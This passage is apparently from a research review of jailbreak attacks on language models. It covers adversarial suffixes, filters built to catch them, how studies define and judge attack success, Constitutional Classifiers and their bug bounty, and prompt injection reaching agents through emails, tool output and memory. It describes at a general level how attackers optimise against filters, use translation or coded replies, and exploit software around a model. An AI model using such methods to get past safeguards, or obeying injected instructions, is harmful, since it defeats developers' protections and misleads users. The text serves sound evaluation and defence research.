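### Filters and patches

Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it and expected some of the printed suffixes to stop working. They doubted that developers could ever fully fix the underlying problem, because a program can generate new suffixes almost without limit and ten years of research had not solved the equivalent problem for images.

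A developer can also screen messages before they reach the model. Random-looking suffixes are easy to detect, and Meade and colleagues cite several such filters. They also cite a defence that changes a few characters in the message, which often breaks the suffix. In 2023, Claude's chat website seemed to have an input filter that its API lacked, so part of Claude's resistance may have come from outside the model.

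Zou and colleagues expected such filters to fail because an attacker can optimize against the filter and the model together, as had happened with image classifiers. Later searches such as LARGO produce suffixes that look like ordinary prose, which makes attacks harder to detect by their strangeness alone. But attackers who can't see a filter's weights or scores have less information to guide their search, and the provider can suspend accounts that send many failed attempts.

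The experiments by Ball, Qi and their colleagues, and those on attention, used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. They explain how suffixes can work, but don't measure how often suffixes succeed against the leading commercial systems of 2026. Zhu and colleagues' report on Anthropic's current classifiers doesn't show this either, since most of its jailbreaks were ciphers.

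## What each study assumed about the attacker and about success

The attacks published between 2019 and July 2023 differ in what the attacker could see and change, and in what the researchers counted as success. The table lists these assumptions roughly in order of publication. Later attacks built on AutoPrompt and soft prompts, which were not attacks themselves.

| Study | Access | What the attacker controls | Limits on the input | Target | Test of success | One input for many requests? |
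|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-2 trigger, 2019 | White-box | Six tokens at the very start | Length | Text resembling racist statements | Human labels | Intended, but not measured on users' text |
| Shin and colleagues, AutoPrompt, 2020 | White-box | A few tokens between a text and a blank | Length | Correct label | Accuracy | Yes |
| Lester and colleagues, soft prompts, 2021 | White-box | Vectors before the input | Number of vectors | Correct answer | Task score | Yes |
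| Guo and colleagues, GBDA, 2021 | White-box | The whole text | Fluency, similar meaning | Any wrong label | Changed label | No |
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Black-box | One question | Fluency | Any offensive answer | Classifier | No |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Black-box | Messages, usually over one to four turns | None | Any harmful reply | Attacker's own rating, preference model's score | No |
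| Jones and colleagues, ARCA, March 2023 | White-box | Every token before the output | Length, and often no tokens from the output | An exact text, or any text with a chosen property | Exact match, or a score for the property | No |
| Users' jailbreaks, 2022–23 | Black-box | One message | None | Answer to a prohibited question | Whether the reply gives prohibited content | Yes |
| Carlini and colleagues, text, June 2023 | White-box | Up to 30 tokens before or after a question | Length | Toxic phrase of one to three tokens | Word lookup | No |
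| Carlini and colleagues, images, June 2023 | White-box | A whole picture | None in practice | Toxic phrase | Toxic phrase in the reply | No |
| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | Black-box | One message | None | Harmful answer on the topic | Human reading | Same technique, applied to each request |
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | White-box to build, black-box to reuse | About 20 tokens after the request | Length | Agreeable opening | Exact string, or an attempt to comply | Yes |

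The two July papers used very different methods in nearly the same setting. In both, the target was a model trained to refuse, the attacker wrote only the user's message, and success usually meant a harmful reply to a particular request. Both dropped ARCA's assumption that the attacker controls the last tokens before the output, as Carlini and colleagues had done in June.

The attacker still needed white-box access, but only to build the suffix. The suffix was again meant to be universal, whereas several earlier searches had started afresh for each target. Producing an exact string was now only a harder side test, and toxic language was no longer the main measure of harm. Carlini and colleagues chose their cap of 30 tokens more to match their brute-force experiments than to make the attack realistic.

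The July attacks also did not have to sound natural or preserve the meaning of an original text. Researchers had a specific argument for dropping this requirement.

### Why the input needs no limit

Attacks on classifiers had to alter the input without changing the right answer. Carlini and colleagues test for toxicity by checking only the model's reply, without comparing the prompt to an original input. They argue that some outputs are wrong whatever the user types, so any input that produces one exposes a failure, even if the input is gibberish.

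The discussion of competing objectives used the example of an assistant that must never reveal how a film ends. If a user asks for the ending in Morse code and the assistant gives it, the assistant has still broken that rule.

Suppose the user's program rewords the question as "How do detective films usually end?" The assistant replies that the least likely suspect is often guilty. This answers a different question and breaks no rule, so it should not count as a successful attack.

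In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back. They reviewed one selected reply per request from Vicuna, and 31 of the 50 merely restated the request in English, probably because the model took translation to be the task. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with attacks that repeatedly reword a request. The new version can drift so far from the original that even a cooperative answer is useless to the attacker.

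The remedy is to let the attacker send anything, but count the attack as a success only if the reply does what the original request asked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this test as $s(R; P)$, where $R$ is the reply and $P$ is the original request, before any rewording.

This doesn't cover every case, because a user could paste in the film's ending and ask the assistant to correct the spelling. The reply would contain the forbidden text but tell the user nothing new. Jones and colleagues addressed a version of this problem by banning prompts that contained tokens from the target output. An attack's input can therefore differ from an ordinary request by any amount, but it must not already contain the harmful content.

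The argument is also weaker for toxic words than for dangerous instructions. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as toxic depends on culture and context.

### Would a real attacker need gradients?

Most people who want to misuse a chatbot have no reason to compute gradients when a copied jailbreak prompt works, and they may not even need a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a common default temperature. With one reply per request, none of the 50 succeeded by any of three automated tests. With 100 replies per request, the strictest test counted 50% of the requests as successes, and an informal manual review found about 42%.

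In 2025, Anthropic also paid outside testers to find prompts that would get past its filters, without giving them access to the model's weights. If hand-written attacks are the main practical danger, success rates for gradient searches are a poor guide to how often misuse will occur.

Carlini and colleagues can reply that they were measuring worst-case behaviour. A gradient search can show that a weakness remains after a developer has blocked every prompt its testers thought of. The objection applies to using gradient attacks to forecast misuse, but not to using them to test a defence.

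### Was the harm new?

Carlini and colleagues concede that the harms they demonstrated, unhelpful advice or abuse that anyone could find online, were "fairly benign". A user gains little by getting a chatbot to produce such text.

They reply that the same attacks would apply to larger and more capable systems, where the output could matter more. This was a prediction in 2023. Zhu and colleagues later supported part of it when they found that the most capable Claude models lose little accuracy when jailbroken, so a successful attack on such a model can still yield competent answers.

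Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set a stricter standard for when a jailbreak adds to the danger. They worry about non-experts getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that to help significantly, the model must be reliable, because a non-expert can't check its claims. It must also assist with nearly all the questions that arise and give detailed, specific answers.

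None of the studies in the table tested for all of these conditions. A single toxic sentence meets none of them, and an agreeable opening doesn't show that what follows is accurate. The early results are therefore good evidence that refusals could fail, but weak evidence about the damage that would result.

### One set of answers, four success rates

The choice of success test can completely change an attack's result. Suppose an attack gets ten replies from the film assistant, and the butler is the film's murderer. The first test counts replies that contain the word "butler", and the second counts only those that contain the exact sentence "The butler did it." The third counts any reply without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". In the fourth, a person judges whether each reply reveals the ending.

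| Answer | Number | Word lookup | Exact string | No refusal phrase | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The butler did it." | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A full account that names the butler | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A full account that calls him "the man who served dinner" | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm sorry to spoil it, but it was the butler." | 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A confident but wrong ending | 1 | No | No | Yes | Depends on the rule |
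| "Sure, here is how the film ends", then nonsense | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| The question repeated in French | 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| "I can't say whether the butler did it." | 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| A plain refusal | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| **Success rate** | **10** | **50%** | **20%** | **70%** | **50% or 60%** |

Word lookup and a strict human reader both give a success rate of 50%, but they classify two of the ten answers differently. Matching the human reader's rate therefore doesn't prove that an automatic test works. If the ten answers were attempts at a single request and one success were enough, all four tests would give 100%.

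Human judgments also depend on the instructions people are given. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people mark a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its advice would fail in practice. This measures whether the model's refusal training worked. Huang and colleagues required a complete, clear answer to the original question, which comes closer to measuring what the attacker gained, although a complete answer can still be wrong.

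Zou and colleagues' paper counts any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the paper's automated check as a search for refusal phrases. Under this kind of check, the translation attack succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases across three models, the highest rate of the eight attacks Nguyen and colleagues compared. When a language model rated how specific and convincing each reply was, the same attack scored 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

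### How reliable are automated judges?

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers now usually have a language model or trained classifier, called a judge, label whether each reply counts as a successful attack. Studies from 2026 disagree about how far to trust these judges, partly because the studies tested them on different kinds of replies.

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which attacked four open models and used a judge called StrongREJECT to select replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

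These errors can reverse a ranking of attacks. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favour. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed. With this correction, Best-of-N fell from the highest rate to the lowest in one comparison. Taking a vote among judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

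However, people labelled only replies that one judge had already classified as harmful. This sample excludes plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and consists mostly of replies that resemble successful attacks. The near-chance accuracy applies to these difficult replies, and the study can't be used to estimate how many real successes StrongREJECT missed.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much higher accuracy on 400 labelled replies that included refusals. JADES, the best of six judges, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT agreed 89.5%. JADES divides a request into smaller questions and scores each one. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes.

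Huang and colleagues excluded refusals from their test set, leaving 330 replies, of which 73 were successful attacks. Eight existing judging methods scored between 29% and 81% accuracy, and the team's own method scored 97%. Accuracy can mislead here, because one of the eight identified no successes and still scored 77.9%, the same as a judge that called every attack a failure.

Mu also used these 330 replies, and StrongREJECT's accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 80.9% in Huang and colleagues' test. The two studies ran its scoring instructions on different language models, which probably explains much of the gap. JADES scored 95.2%, beating Huang and colleagues' own method. Mu points out that each of the two sets of replies came from a team that also designed one of the judges, so each set may favour its team's idea of success.

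### When success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, some success rates wouldn't be comparable, because they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that an attack which only varies how a model samples its replies had beaten GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, by 89% to 31%. GCG had one reply per request, while the other attack generated 392 and submitted the most promising one. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies would be 98%.

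They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge. A new attack that gets many attempts should therefore have to beat sending the unchanged request the same number of times.

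Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, and a high success rate on those is not evidence that a model is unsafe. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two would not.

A judge can also make equally safe models look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

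$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. Researchers therefore need to report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

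Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of attempts can change which attack appears stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that rewords requests initially succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for one that embeds them in a fictional scenario. They then cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fiction attack five replies instead of one. The rewording attack's success rate fell to 16%, and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. They used only 50 requests and did not repeat the runs or validate their judge independently, so the exact figures matter less than the reversal.

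### How the threat model has changed

The studies of 2023 mostly tested whether an attacker could make a model produce harmful text. A developer can now stop that text from reaching the user even when the model produces it. Sharma and colleagues describe a system in which one classifier checks the model's input and another checks its output. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful and can stop it midway, so an attacker who gets the model to start by agreeing may still not get the answer. The input classifier also looks for attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier could miss a coded reply.

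Sharma and colleagues also use "universal" in a more demanding sense than Wallace and colleagues did in 2019. They mean a prompting strategy, possibly automated and not necessarily a fixed string, that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in one subject area. Their bug bounty invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten prohibited questions. An attack with the universal suffix's 84% success rate on Llama 2 would succeed on all ten only about 17% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

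The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. No one got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no one got answers to more than six. One report had seemed to succeed, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the filter flagged the reply. An attacker can therefore exploit the software around the model as well as the model and its filters.

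That prototype also refused many more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues tested a more practical version with automated attacks, and it refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The bounty results and the evidence of low overhead therefore come from different systems. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor and thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organization FAR.AI for attacking various versions of it.

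Agents, systems that plan and use tools on a user's behalf, have also changed the threat model because hostile text can reach them by more routes. Besides the web pages and emails used in indirect prompt injection, it can arrive in a tool's output, a message from another agent or the system's stored memory, where it may take effect only in a later session. Mia and colleagues separate an attack's route from the attacker's goal. They mainly assume an attacker who controls such text but cannot change the developer's instructions or the model's weights. They count an injected instruction as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy.

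The argument for leaving the input unlimited is weaker here, because it depends on some outputs being wrong whatever the input. An agent that forwards an email is doing its job if its owner asked it to, but has failed if the instruction came from a web page it was reading. A judge has to know who gave the instruction, as well as what the agent did, to decide whether such an attack succeeded.
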